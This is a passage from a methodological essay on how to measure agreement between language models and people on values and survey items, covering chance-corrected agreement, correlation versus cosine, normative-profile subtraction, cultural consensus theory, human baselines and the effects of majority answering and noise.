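Some studies compute alpha among people and then again with a model added to the group. In *PRAIB* (2026), alpha among human reviewers of papers for two AI conferences was between 0.176 and 0.367, and GPT-5 was the only model that consistently maintained or raised it when added. *PRAIB* concludes that GPT-5 fits in with the panel better than another human reviewer would. That may be true, but a model could also raise alpha by always giving the score that reviewers would give on average, because that score is closer to the reviewers' scores than those scores are to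 one another.

### Cosine and correlation of answer profiles

Written as a formula, the cosine similarity of two lists of answers x and y is

cosine = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² × Σyᵢ²)

The Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of two lists after subtracting each list's own mean from its entries, as *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) points out. Without that step, cosine similarity is high almost automatically. Suppose one person rates honesty 7, equality 6 and wealth 5 on a seven-point scale, and another rates them 5, 6 and 7. They rank the three values in opposite orders, so their correlation is −1, but their cosine similarity is (35 + 36 + 35) / 110 = 0.96.

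If both lists have mean m, standard deviation s and correlation r, then

cosine = (m² + r × s²) / (m² + s²)

Two uncorrelated lists of scores, each with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, have a cosine similarity of 0.92. In *The relation between Pearson's correlation coefficient r and Salton's cosine measure*, Egghe and Leydesdorff (2009) derive the general relation and show that when all scores are positive, the cosine is positive even if the correlation is zero.

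The cosine similarities in *Utility Engineering* are probably not inflated by an offset in the utilities. Thurstone's method uses only differences between utilities, so adding 10 to each model's 500 utilities would leave every predicted choice unchanged but push the cosines towards 1. If each model's utilities average zero, however, cosine and correlation are equal. The paper describes its cosine values as correlations and puts the scale of its utilities at −3 to 3, which suggests that the utilities are centred near zero.

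Correlation has drawbacks too, because it ignores the level and spread of the answers. A model that rates every act two points more acceptable than a person does would correlate perfectly with that person without ever giving the same answer. *Trust your neighbors* (2021), a survey of recommender systems, treats ignoring level and spread as an advantage for comparing users' ratings, since some users rate more generously than others. Correlation also includes whatever nearly everyone shares, such as putting kindness above power, unless the researcher also subtracts the average profile.

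Correlations between value profiles are higher still, because each score averages several answers. Suppose that two respondents answer 40 items, four for each of ten values. On every value, one respondent is a point higher on two items and a point lower on the other two. Their ten averages are identical, so the profiles correlate at 1, even though the respondents answered every item differently. A correlation over only ten scores is also imprecise. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.90 would have a 95% interval from about 0.62 to 0.98.

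### Distances between answer distributions

If a study has many answers to each item from both people and models, it can compare how the answers are distributed. For distributions P and Q with average M, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JS = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

where H is the entropy, −Σp log₂ p, which is larger the more evenly the answers spread over the options. JS is 0 for identical distributions and 1 if they have no answer in common. Some studies report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, so it is worth checking which one a figure refers to.

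JS ignores the order of the answers. If everyone in one group chooses 1 on a five-point scale, the divergence is 1 whether everyone in the other group chooses 2 or 5. The Wasserstein distance does distinguish the two cases:

W = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|

Here F(k) and G(k) are the shares of each group that answer k or lower. W is the average number of points answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone in one group answers 1, W is 1 when everyone in the other group answers 2, and 4 when they all answer 5. This measure assumes that all steps on the scale are equally large, which may not be true for labels such as "agree" and "strongly agree".

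Like the overlap between countries, both measures can show a perfect match between groups whose members disagree. They can also mislead when one side gives only one answer. On the nurse's letter, where 66 people in 100 say yes, a model that always says yes has a JS of 0.20 from the population. But each person also gives only one answer. Those who say yes are at 0.20 and those who say no are at 0.45, which averages to 0.28, so the model is closer to the population than individual people are on average.

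### Adjusting for right answers

Expected agreement can also be based on something other than answer frequencies. Nakayashiki and Watanabe based theirs on the position and length of sentences. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) based theirs on accuracy in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They studied exam questions, on which two good models often agree simply because both are right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%.

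An existing measure, error consistency, subtracts this 82%. Goel and colleagues see two weaknesses in it. It counts two different wrong answers as a match, and it ignores how confident each model is. Their own measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. Observed agreement is the chance that both would pick the same option if each drew one at random according to its probabilities, p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …, averaged over the questions. For questions with k options,

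expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option. The second term assumes that each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. CAPA then combines observed and expected agreement in the same way as kappa. For example, if two models each give the right one of four options an average probability of 80%, expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. An observed agreement of 0.75 would then give a CAPA of 0.28.

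Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two collections of exam questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy, so the stronger models made more similar mistakes, and their right answers alone don't explain how alike they were. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of it. The comparison covers only models, so it does not show whether people's mistakes also become more alike as their skill increases.

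The adjustment does not apply directly to value questions, which have no agreed right answer, so a₁ and a₂ are undefined. Conversely, Goel and colleagues consider kappa unsuitable for exams because it comes from surveys, where accuracy has no meaning.

Treating the human majority's answer as the right one would subtract the models' agreement with most people, which is part of what a study of values is meant to measure. It would also show similarity where there is none. Suppose that people split 95 to 5 on half the items and 55 to 45 on the rest. On average, a person sides with the majority 75% of the time, so expected agreement is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Two people drawn at random actually agree 70.5% of the time, which gives a score of 0.21. The score is positive only because minority answers are more common on the contested items, so two people's departures from the majority tend to fall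 on the same items.

### How to report a comparison

A useful comparison applies the same measure to people and models on the same items, and reports both raw and chance-corrected agreement, with intervals that reflect the number of items. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. Two researchers and three models classified students' mistakes in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. The researchers agreed on 71 excerpts and had a kappa of 0.588, while pairs of models had kappas between 0.755 and 0.781. However, each model's label was a majority vote over three runs, while each researcher answered once.

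People can also agree with each other more than models do. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), seven models labelled features of rituals with an average pairwise kappa of 0.233, compared with 0.573 for two people.

Human agreement also varies a good deal from task to task, so a fixed standard cannot replace it. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 text-labelling studies. Alpha among people averaged 0.61 in the seven studies where they agreed more and 0.28 in the other seven.

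Reporting more than one measure shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of measure. In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) had people and models decide whether 150 German texts used moral values to press a demand. On both Fleiss' kappa and PABAK, models agreed with one another about as much as people did, and the most experienced annotators agreed most.

Cohn and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling the items. In each of 1,000 rounds, they drew 100 items at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and computed agreement on that selection. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the three models together, alpha was 0.769, with an interval from 0.671 to 0.854. A study should resample whole items rather than pairs of answers, because the 190 pairs that twenty models form on each item all depend on the same question and the same twenty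 answers. To compare people with models, a study should compute the difference in agreement between them in every round, since an item that divides people may also divide models.

This matters for small gaps, such as frontier models' 3.1-point lead over people in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. With 500 items, each given yes/no verdicts by three models and three people, the 95% margin of error on that lead is about three points either way if the two groups' disagreements fall on unrelated items. The lead is then barely distinguishable from zero, though the margin would be narrower if the same items divided both groups.

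## How much agreement comes from an average profile that most people share?

Two strangers who fill in the same personality questionnaire usually give correlated answers, even if they aren't alike in any particular way. Most people are more willing to call themselves friendly than lazy, and that alone makes the answers correlate. Psychologists have struggled with this problem since the 1950s. Their methods also suit language models, because two models can match simply by both resembling the average person.

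Borkenau and Leising (2016), in *A More Complete Picture of Personality*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary man called Tim. On scales from 0 to 9, Tim scores 5 for lazy, 7 for self-assured and 7 for friendly. The mean scores are 3, 6 and 8, and together they form the average profile, which psychologists call the normative profile. Subtracting it from Tim's scores leaves +2, +1 and −1, so he is lazier, more self-assured and less friendly than average.

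A woman who differs from the average in exactly the opposite way from Tim has scores of 1, 5 and 9. Her scores correlate with Tim's at 0.87, but subtracting the average profile from both changes the correlation to −1. The two therefore have no distinctive agreement, which is the similarity that remains after this subtraction.

### From "empathy" tests to flattering profiles

In the early 1950s, psychologists measured empathy by asking one person to predict another's questionnaire answers. Cronbach's *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (1954) split the squared error of these predictions into four parts. The first two reflect whether the judge's predictions are too high or too low overall, and whether the judge knows which people tend to give higher answers. The third, stereotype accuracy, reflects whether the judge knows which items people generally give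 high answers to. Only the fourth, differential accuracy, reflects whether the judge knows how people differ from one another on a given item.

Cronbach tested this on eight job candidates who had interviewed one another. Their predictions of the item means correlated with the real means at about 0.7 on average, but their predictions of individual differences were mostly poor. Cronbach warned that eight people are too few to generalise from, but a judge could clearly seem perceptive just by describing a typical person.

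Allik, Borkenau and colleagues write in *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* (2015) that Cronbach's critique stopped nearly all research on agreement between self-ratings and other people's ratings for several decades, although fairly simple remedies existed. Furr gave the field a standard remedy in *A Framework for Profile Similarity* (2008), subtracting the average profile and analysing what is left.

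Wood and Furr added in 2016 that the average profile is also flattering. *The correlation between social desirability and endorsement rate of test items* cites studies from the 1950s which found that the more desirable a statement sounds, the more people say it is true of them. Two profiles may therefore match only because both are favourable. Borkenau and Leising report that people describe those they like in terms closer to the average profile, and that descriptions of liked people resemble one another more than descriptions of disliked people do. One explanation is that there are more ways to fall short of an ideal than to meet it.

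The average profile could matter a good deal for chat assistants. Developers use raters' judgments in post-training, and raters presumably prefer answers that sound decent. Models that have learned to give the most acceptable answer would resemble the average profile, and therefore each other.

### How strongly two strangers should agree

We can calculate how much agreement an average profile produces. Write each answer as a sum of three parts:

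answer = item mean + respondent's general level + remainder

The general level is how high this respondent answers overall. The remainder is whatever the other two parts do not account for, including random variation.

A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of two standard deviations, all taken across the items. A respondent's general level is the same on every item, so it has no effect on any of these. If two respondents are unrelated, their remainders have nothing in common. The only thing their answers share is the item means, so the covariance equals the variance of those means. Each respondent's own variance is the item variance plus the remainder variance. If the remainder variance is the same for both, then

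expected correlation = item variance / (item variance + remainder variance)

If the item variance equals the remainder variance, two unrelated people correlate at 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If the item variance is one tenth of the remainder variance, they correlate at 0.1/(0.1 + 1) = 0.09. The correlation is higher in the first case because the items' average answers differ more, not because people's remainders are more alike. How much the average answers differ depends partly on which items the researcher chose.

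By the same formula, models could agree more than people do without having any slant of their own. Suppose people correlate at 0.5, and models follow the same average profile with a quarter of people's remainder variance. Two models then correlate at 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, even if their remainders are unrelated. The models would agree more than the human baseline, but only because each stays closer to the average answers.

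### How much is left in human data

Ibrahim, Brill and colleagues (2023), in *The impostor phenomenon in the eye of knowledgeable others*, had 155 people answer 30 questions about feeling like a fraud despite their achievements. Each person's mother and a friend answered the same questions about them. Agreement between the self-ratings and the ratings by mothers and friends was 0.41 to 0.47, and fell to 0.23 to 0.29 once the average profile was removed.

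These pairs are two descriptions of one person, so some distinctive agreement should remain. Under the three-part model, raw agreement R and distinctive agreement d also give an estimate of how strongly two unrelated profiles would correlate:

s = (R − d) / (1 − d)

Solving this for d gives (R − s)/(1 − s). This has the same form as kappa, but uses the agreement between strangers instead of the agreement expected from answer frequencies. The last column of the table gives rough estimates from this formula.

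| Profiles compared | Raw agreement | Average profile removed | Implied agreement of strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self and mother (Ibrahim and colleagues) | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Self and friend (Ibrahim and colleagues) | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Self and informant (Allik and colleagues) | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

Allik and colleagues studied 4,115 pairs from four European samples, using a questionnaire that measures 30 traits. Removing the average profile raised agreement, rather than lowering it, for between 15% and 22% of pairs, depending on the sample.

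A similar drop occurs when people are compared with themselves. In *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences*, people's descriptions of an ideal partner correlated at 0.73 with their own descriptions 13 years later, and at 0.53 after the average profile was removed.

*Similarity of vocational interest profiles within families* measures agreement between strangers more directly. It compares real families with 1,000 data sets in which each child is paired with a random mother and father from other families. Daughters are paired only with parents who have a daughter, because the average profile differs between the sexes. For the same reason, *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being* subtracts separate averages for men and women.

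Removing the average profile can change a study's conclusion. Ibrahim and colleagues expected that people who feel like frauds would hide their doubts, so others would judge them less accurately. Raw agreement with the mother fell as impostor scores rose, with a correlation of −0.31. The correlation for distinctive agreement, which excludes the average profile, was only −0.08. Mothers of high scorers apparently knew their children's peculiarities about as well as other mothers did, but these children were less typical, so the average profile described them less well.

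Similarly, the stronger models in *Utility Engineering* may resemble one another more because each comes closer to what people prefer on average. Without human answers for the 500 outcomes, we can't calculate that average profile and subtract it.

### Subtracting the human average from models

To apply the method to models, take the mean human answer to each item and subtract it from each model's answer. Then correlate what remains for every pair of models, and do the same for pairs of people. Here is an invented example with four statements on a seven-point scale:

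| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mean | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Model A | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Model B | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Model C | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

Models A and B correlate at 0.89, and A and C at 0.95, so the models in each pair look very similar. Subtracting the human mean for each item leaves 0, +1, −1, 0 for A; +1, 0, 0, −1 for B; and −1, +1, −1, +1 for C. The correlation between A and B falls to 0 because they agreed only in following the human pattern. A and C still correlate at 0.71 because they also depart from that pattern in the same direction on items 2 and 3.

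Distinctive agreement between random pairs of people from the population that supplied the means will average close to zero, because the departures from the mean cancel out at each item. Pairs who have something in common, such as a country or a political party, are a more useful comparison for models. If distinctive agreement is 0.3 between two models and 0.1 between two members of the same party, the models share much more than the party members do.

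The human means need to be fairly precise, because any error in them enters every model's remainder and makes the models look more alike than they are. If the means come from ten people per item and the models' own remainder variance is a tenth of people's, two unrelated models would correlate at 0.5. With 200 people per item, this false correlation would shrink to about 0.05.

A positive figure means that the models depart from the average person in the same direction on the same items more than random pairs of people do. The models may share a slant of their own, but they would also get a positive figure if they all gave the majority answer. On the nurse's letter, for example, 66% of people say yes. If we score yes as 1 and no as 0, the human mean is 0.66, and a model that says yes has a remainder of +0.34. On an item where 34% say yes, a model that gives the majority answer, no, has a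 remainder of −0.34. Models that always give the majority answer therefore have identical remainders, and their distinctive agreement is 1.

The direction of the models' shared departures from the human pattern helps to separate two explanations for them. If models always depart towards the side that most people already take, they are exaggerating the human pattern. If they depart together towards the minority side on many items, they have something in common that most people lack. A study could also ask people how desirable each answer sounds and check whether the models lean towards the more desirable one. *Similarity and Positivity of Personality Profiles Consistently Predict Relationship Satisfaction in Dyads* takes a comparable approach to couples, entering the positivity of their profiles into the analysis separately instead of subtracting an average.

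Subtracting the models' own mean would remove everything the models have in common, including any shared slant. The remainders would then add up to zero at each item, so the average correlation between twenty models would have to be about −1/19, or −0.05, however much they agree. The correlations could still show which models are unusually close to each other, such as two from the same developer, but not whether models in general converge.

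### One answer key or two?

In 1986, the anthropologists Romney and Weller and the mathematical psychologist Batchelder used shared answers to infer what a culture regards as correct, without having an answer key. Their cultural consensus theory assumes that a single key exists and that each respondent either knows the answer to an item, with a probability called competence, or guesses. Competence here means closeness to the shared answers, whether or not those answers are true.

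Two respondents with competences D₁ and D₂ both know the answer with probability D₁ × D₂. In all other cases they match only by luck, which for an item with L options happens one time in L. Correcting for this luck leaves

corrected agreement = (L × raw agreement − 1) / (L − 1) = D₁ × D₂

On yes/no items, respondents with competences of 0.8 and 0.5 give the same answer 70% of the time, and their corrected agreement is 0.4. With three respondents, the corrected agreements are enough to calculate each one's competence without knowing the right answers. If the corrected agreements are 0.40 between the first and second, 0.56 between the first and third, and 0.35 between the second and third, the first respondent's competence is √(0.40 × 0.56 / 0.35) = 0.8.

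The method is valid only if there is a single key. To test this, researchers put the corrected agreement of every pair into a square table and compute its eigenvalues, which show how much of the table one underlying pattern reproduces and how much each further pattern adds. A common rule accepts a single key if the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second and no competence is negative.

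Suppose instead that twenty respondents form two groups of ten with unrelated answer keys, and everyone has a competence of 0.8 on their own group's key. Corrected agreement is 0.64 within each group and 0 between them. The first two eigenvalues are equal, so the data correctly fail the test. If the groups have fifteen and five members, however, the first eigenvalue is exactly three times the second, and the data just pass. The only sign of the smaller group is then that its members' estimated competences are near zero. These estimates would be negative if the smaller group's key were the reverse of the larger group's.

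The theory gives a simple check on whether models and people follow the same answer key. If they do, and competence is similar within each group, corrected agreement between a model and a person should be the geometric mean of corrected agreement between two models and between two people, so it cannot be lower than both.

The verdicts in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* nearly fit a single average profile shared by people and models. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.762 between people and 0.824 between frontier models. If both groups shared one profile, raw agreement between a model and a person should be 0.896. The models' agreement with the human majority was about one percentage point lower, and their agreement with individual people was probably lower still. But a shortfall of this size could be due to chance.

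The reasons matched much less well. A model and a person overlapped less in the moral principles they named than two people or two models did. The overlap scores are not corrected for chance, and they also depend on how many principles each respondent names. But we would expect this pattern if models partly had their own shared way of explaining moral judgments.

### Ten models answering for ten countries

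In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied a version of the theory to the World Values Survey. They used 146 questions from its seventh round, grouped into 12 domains, and human answers from ten countries. Five of the countries are ethnically fairly uniform (Germany, Japan, Armenia, Greece and the Netherlands) and five are more diverse (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States). Ten models, including GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 120B and several versions of Llama and Qwen, answered each question under six prompts, which gave 60 sets of answers per country.

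Pothugunta and Lalor measured agreement by correlating respondents' answers, separately for people and for models, and calculated the share of the variance explained by the first pattern. When everyone agrees to a similar degree, this share is close to the average correlation between respondents. They then estimated each group's consensus answers, giving more weight to more competent respondents, and counted how often the two groups' consensus answers matched after rounding.

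The table shows six of the domains. A positive excess means the first pattern explains more of the variance among models than among people.

| Domain | Matching answers, diverse countries | Matching answers, uniform countries | Models' excess, diverse countries | Models' excess, uniform countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 1.00 | 0.80 | +0.17 | +0.18 |
| Corruption | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.23 | +0.12 |
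| Science and technology | 0.36 | 0.48 | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Economic values | 0.28 | 0.32 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Ethical values and norms | 0.34 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.22 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.44 | 0.36 | −0.03 | −0.31 |

Models agreed with one another more than people did in 10 of the 12 domains for the diverse countries and in 8 for the uniform ones. On religion and corruption, the models' consensus answers mostly matched those of people. This would be expected if models and people shared one set of typical answers and models kept closer to it. On science and economic values, models also agreed strongly with one another, but mostly on different answers from people, as if they had their own set of typical answers. On ethical values, the domain closest to moral questions, models agreed with one another less than people did.

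The evidence for a separate key is weaker than it looks, because a consensus answer counts as matching only if it rounds to the same point on the scale. The science questions use a ten-point scale and the corruption questions a four-point one, so a small difference is more likely to count as a mismatch on the science questions.

Corruption, science and well-being also have only five questions each, and correlations over five answers vary widely by chance. The first pattern must explain at least a quarter of the variance even if everyone answers at random. Correlation is also undefined for a person who gives the same answer to every question. The well-being questions ask how often a family has gone without food, medicine or shelter, so correlation can't measure agreement among people who answer "never" to all five, even if the whole country answers that way.

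Some of the 60 sets of answers come from the same model under different prompts, whereas each person answered only once. About one pair of sets in twelve compares a model with itself, so the sets do not come from 60 independent respondents.

The biggest limitation for a study of values is that the prompts asked how someone from a given country would answer, so the models were predicting other people's answers, much like the judges in Cronbach's data. A model that can predict the typical Peruvian answer would score well however it answers when asked for its own view. Ten models could also agree about Peru because they had all learned the same facts or the same stereotype.

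## Which humans should a model be compared with, and on how many answers?

A study can compare models with individual people, as Machidon and colleagues did, or with a whole country's typical answers, as Pothugunta and Lalor did. These baselines can differ widely. National averages of basic values correlate at 0.8 to 0.9 between countries, even if two people from the same country have little in common. A correlation of 0.85 between two models could therefore be remarkable or ordinary, depending on the baseline. The number of answers also matters, because a profile built from thousands of answers contains much less noise than one built from a hundred.

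### Five possible baselines

| Human figure | Model figure that it suits |
|---|---|
| Two random people from anywhere in the world | Single answers from two models, if the question is how much variety is lost when people everywhere consult models |
| Two people from one country or social group | Single answers from two models, if the models may have learned mainly from that group |
| One person asked twice | Two calls to the same model |
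| The averages of two countries | The averages of two groups of models, such as American and Chinese ones |
| The averages of two random samples from one population | Two models, each averaged over many calls or prompts |

The first two baselines are nearly the same for basic values, but they differ for attitudes to abortion or homosexuality, where a pair of people from a single group is the stricter test. If two models agree no more than two American graduates do, their agreement may only reflect whose writing they learned from.

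Asking people the same question twice shows how often they agree with themselves. If each answer is an independent draw, two respondents cannot agree on an item more often than the average of their two self-agreement rates. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses self-agreement as the human baseline for simulated survey respondents. In one of its surveys, most people answered the items again after ten days, while for the American General Social Survey the gap was two years. Some people really change their minds in that time, so the study treats the human figure as a lower bound on reliability.

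The last baseline shows how much mismatch comes from sampling alone. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) compares simulated respondents with 100 real people, then does the same with a second sample of 100 real people. The second human sample scored 0.99 on how answers are distributed, while no language model exceeded 0.90. But the two human samples matched at only 0.53 on the demographic part of the score. Without the second sample, readers would not know that a model can beat the human baseline on that part by luck.

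### Country or social position?

A researcher who wants to compare models with people from one group still has to decide what kind of group to use. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) used the European Social Survey to study which people models resemble. The survey data, collected in 2023 and 2024, contain answers from 50,116 people in 30 countries. The researchers put the survey's 47 general questions on values and opinions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

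Each person gets a similarity score with each model. For one question, the score is

1 − (distance between the two answers) / (number of points on the scale)

and the study averages this over the questions that all ten models answered. It then tries to predict people's scores from their country, from 15 social variables such as education, income and religion, or from both.

Country alone explained between 7.3% of the variance (for Mistral Large) and 27.8% (for Claude Opus 4.6). For every model, country explained about as much as the 15 social variables combined, or more. On average, Swedes were closest to the models and Bulgarians furthest away, with a gap of 0.09. The gap was 0.05 between Protestants and Muslims, and 0.04 between the people most and least comfortable with their household income.

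Sweden and Bulgaria also differ in income, education and religion, so these factors could explain the differences between countries. Wightman and colleagues checked this by reweighting each country's respondents so that all countries had roughly the same social mix. The differences hardly shrank.

On the 21 items that measure Schwartz's basic values, country explained much less for the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium than it did on the full set of questions, and less than social position did. This is consistent with people's own basic values differing little between countries. The full set also includes questions on gay rights, gender equality and climate change. A baseline for questions on such topics should match both the country and the social position of the people whom the models resemble, but country matters less for abstract values.

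Neither country nor social position describes an individual well. Together they explained 28% to 43% of the variance in similarity scores, so most of the variance is between people from the same country with similar social positions.

### One respondent or the average of many?

A language model learns from text written by a vast number of people, but it answers like one respondent. Should the baseline come from a population or from an individual?

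Several findings favour treating a model as an individual, because models mostly don't spread their answers over the options as a population does. Nguyen and colleagues found that most of their 35 models gave "yes" a probability close to 0 or 1, even though people split almost evenly on many of the same claims.

Models also have stable peculiarities. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, including pleasantness and morality, five times each. Ratings shared by all the models accounted for 32.1% of the variance. Another 16.9% came from how individual models rated particular words, apart from random variation and any general tendency to rate high or low. A model's peculiarities on one scale were also better predicted by its own peculiarities on the other scales than by those of other models. Taken at face value, these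 shares imply that two models' ratings would correlate at about 0.66 (32.1 / (32.1 + 16.9)) if all random variation were removed.

The case for treating a model as an average is that models are good at predicting what is typical. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings by 555 Americans of how appropriate various acts are, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average ratings than any participant did. Three later models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each came closer than at least 96% of participants.

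But the models had to estimate the average rating, while the participants gave their own. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are reporting a shared norm. This is plausible for singing in a lift, but much less so for abortion, where someone who disagrees with the majority has not misjudged anything.

Studies that use models to imitate particular people also find that the answers resemble an average. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), models made their largest errors mostly on the items where people differ most. Predicting the human mean for everyone also fails on those items, and its errors correlate with the models' errors at 0.71. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models imitate the average of a group far better than they imitate any individual in it. Models came closest to the real spread of opinion when asked for the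 whole distribution, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.011 to 0.023, compared with 0.056 to 0.090 when asked for single answers.

Models contain a good deal of information about how opinions vary, but their single answers show little of that variation. In this respect, a model resembles a respondent who has read everyone's answers and reports the most common one, rather than a typical person or a population.

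The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) points out that the choice also affects what counts as reliable. If researchers treat a model as a single respondent, a change in its answer when the options are reordered is a fault. If they treat it as a population, they vary the prompts on purpose and count the results as answers from different members.

### The arithmetic of majority answering

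Suppose that people split 70 to 30 on every item. By the pair-agreement formula, two people agree 58% of the time. A model that always gives the majority answer agrees with a random person 70% of the time, and two such models agree 100% of the time. These models have no bias of their own, in the sense that they never take a side that most people reject.

A study of these models could truthfully report that they agree with each other far more than people do, and that a model agrees with people more often (70%) than people agree with one another (58%). Both results would come from comparing something like a majority vote with single votes.

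A fairer opponent is another majority vote. Take two panels of 20 random people, let each panel vote on every item, and settle ties by tossing a coin:

| Split among people | Two people agree | Model and person agree | Two panels of 20 agree | Two models agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 5 | 90.5% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 70 to 30 | 58% | 70% | 94% | 100% |
| 55 to 45 | 50.5% | 55% | 56% | 100% |

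When people split 70 to 30, having them vote in panels removes most of the gap between people and models. The gap remains at 55 to 45, because a panel of 20 is too small to identify such a narrow majority reliably.

The researcher's own procedure can create majority answering. Two models that have learned the 70 to 30 split and answer at random in those proportions will agree 58% of the time if each is called once, just as two people would. If the researcher asks each model 20 times and keeps its most frequent answer, agreement rises to 94%, the same as for the panels. Wightman and colleagues took a majority vote over 20 calls. That is a reasonable way to find a model's usual answer, but single human answers would then be the wrong baseline for agreement between the models.

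On rating scales, the counterpart to the majority answer is an answer near the middle. If people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, two people are 1.6 points apart on average, but someone who always picks the midpoint is on average 1.2 points from a random person. Wightman and colleagues' measure would give the midpoint a score of 0.76 and another person 0.68. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which tended to choose middle answers, had the two highest average scores of the ten models (0.745 and 0.708), so their scores may reflect caution as much as shared values. Wightman and colleagues also scored an imaginary model that always picks the midpoint, and concluded that this effect does not explain the main differences they found between groups of people.

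Real answers often show the same concentration. In *The One-Word Census*, the most common answer in a category was given by 69% of the models on average, compared with 36% of people's first responses. The gap was especially wide for trees, where 95% of the models and 31% of people answered "oak". Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people but appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. The human answers came from American undergraduates around 2004 and the procedures differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

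In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), people and models completed analogies, and raters preferred the models' completions. The most common completion made up 64% of the human answers and 85% of the models'. When the study compared only the most common completions from each side, no model was significantly better than people overall, and two were rated lower. The models had been rated higher largely because they left out the rarer answers that people gave.

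### What noise does to a correlation

Random variation lowers correlations, and by a known amount. The attenuation formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

where reliability is the share of the variance in a respondent's scores that is not noise. The correlation between two rounds of answers from the same respondent estimates it.

Suppose two people's real views correlate at 0.8, and so do those of two models. If the people's answers have a reliability of 0.6, their observed correlation is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the models' answers have a reliability of 0.98, theirs is 0.78. The models look far more alike, although only the amount of noise differs.

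This imbalance is common because people usually answer each item once. They get tired, want to be paid, and may remember their earlier answer if they see an item again. A model starts each call with no memory of the last one, so researchers can cheaply ask it dozens of times and average the results. If one answer has a reliability of 0.6, the average of 20 answers has a reliability of 20 × 0.6 / (1 + 19 × 0.6), or 0.97.

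How much averaging matters depends on the model. In Wightman and colleagues' data, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in all 20 calls on 77% of the questions, while DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%. When they resampled DeepSeek V4's 20 answers 200 times, the majority answer changed at least once on 23 of 45 questions.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends retesting even at a temperature of zero, partly because unannounced model updates can change the answers. It also recommends rewording the questions, since a model may give the same answer every time to one wording and a different answer to another. Averaging several answers can also help. For all ten models, Kriegmair and Wulff's averages of five random answers matched human ratings slightly better than single answers at temperature zero.

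Averaging a model's answers removes noise, but it does not make the model answer like any particular person. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 31 models played 30 real survey respondents, answering 20 times for each. On one item, the correlation between the average of the 20 answers and the real person's answer was only 0.05 for a typical model and 0.26 for the best one. The best model never used the lowest point on the scale, which 8 of the 30 people had chosen.

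There are two ways to compare people and models fairly. One is to divide the observed correlation by the square root in the formula. This overcorrects if the reliability estimate is too low, as it will be when people change their minds between the two rounds. It also assumes that errors are unrelated, which is false for two models that both favour the first option. The other way is to keep only one answer per item from each model, which is simpler and reflects what a user normally sees.

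### Common sense, scored both ways

Nguyen and colleagues treated the same models first as individuals and then as populations, using the 4,407 claims that Whiting and Watts had collected. Of the 35 models, 34 came out between October 2022 and June 2024, and the other, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

When a model is treated as an individual, its commonsensicality score combines how often it agrees with the human majority and how often it correctly predicts the majority's view. People are scored the same way. Nguyen and colleagues compared a model with each person on the 50 claims that person had rated.

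The median person scored 79.4% and the average model 71.9%. Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the human median. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people. People have a slight advantage because their own votes help decide the majority. Counting the model's vote as well raised the models' scores by one to two points but hardly changed their order.

A model that always gave the majority answer would have scored close to 100%, and these models fell well short of that. GPT-5 sided with the majority on 71.9% of the claims and predicted it on 79.6%. With only about 23 raters per claim, some of the majorities surely arose by chance, but the typical person faced the same problem and did better.

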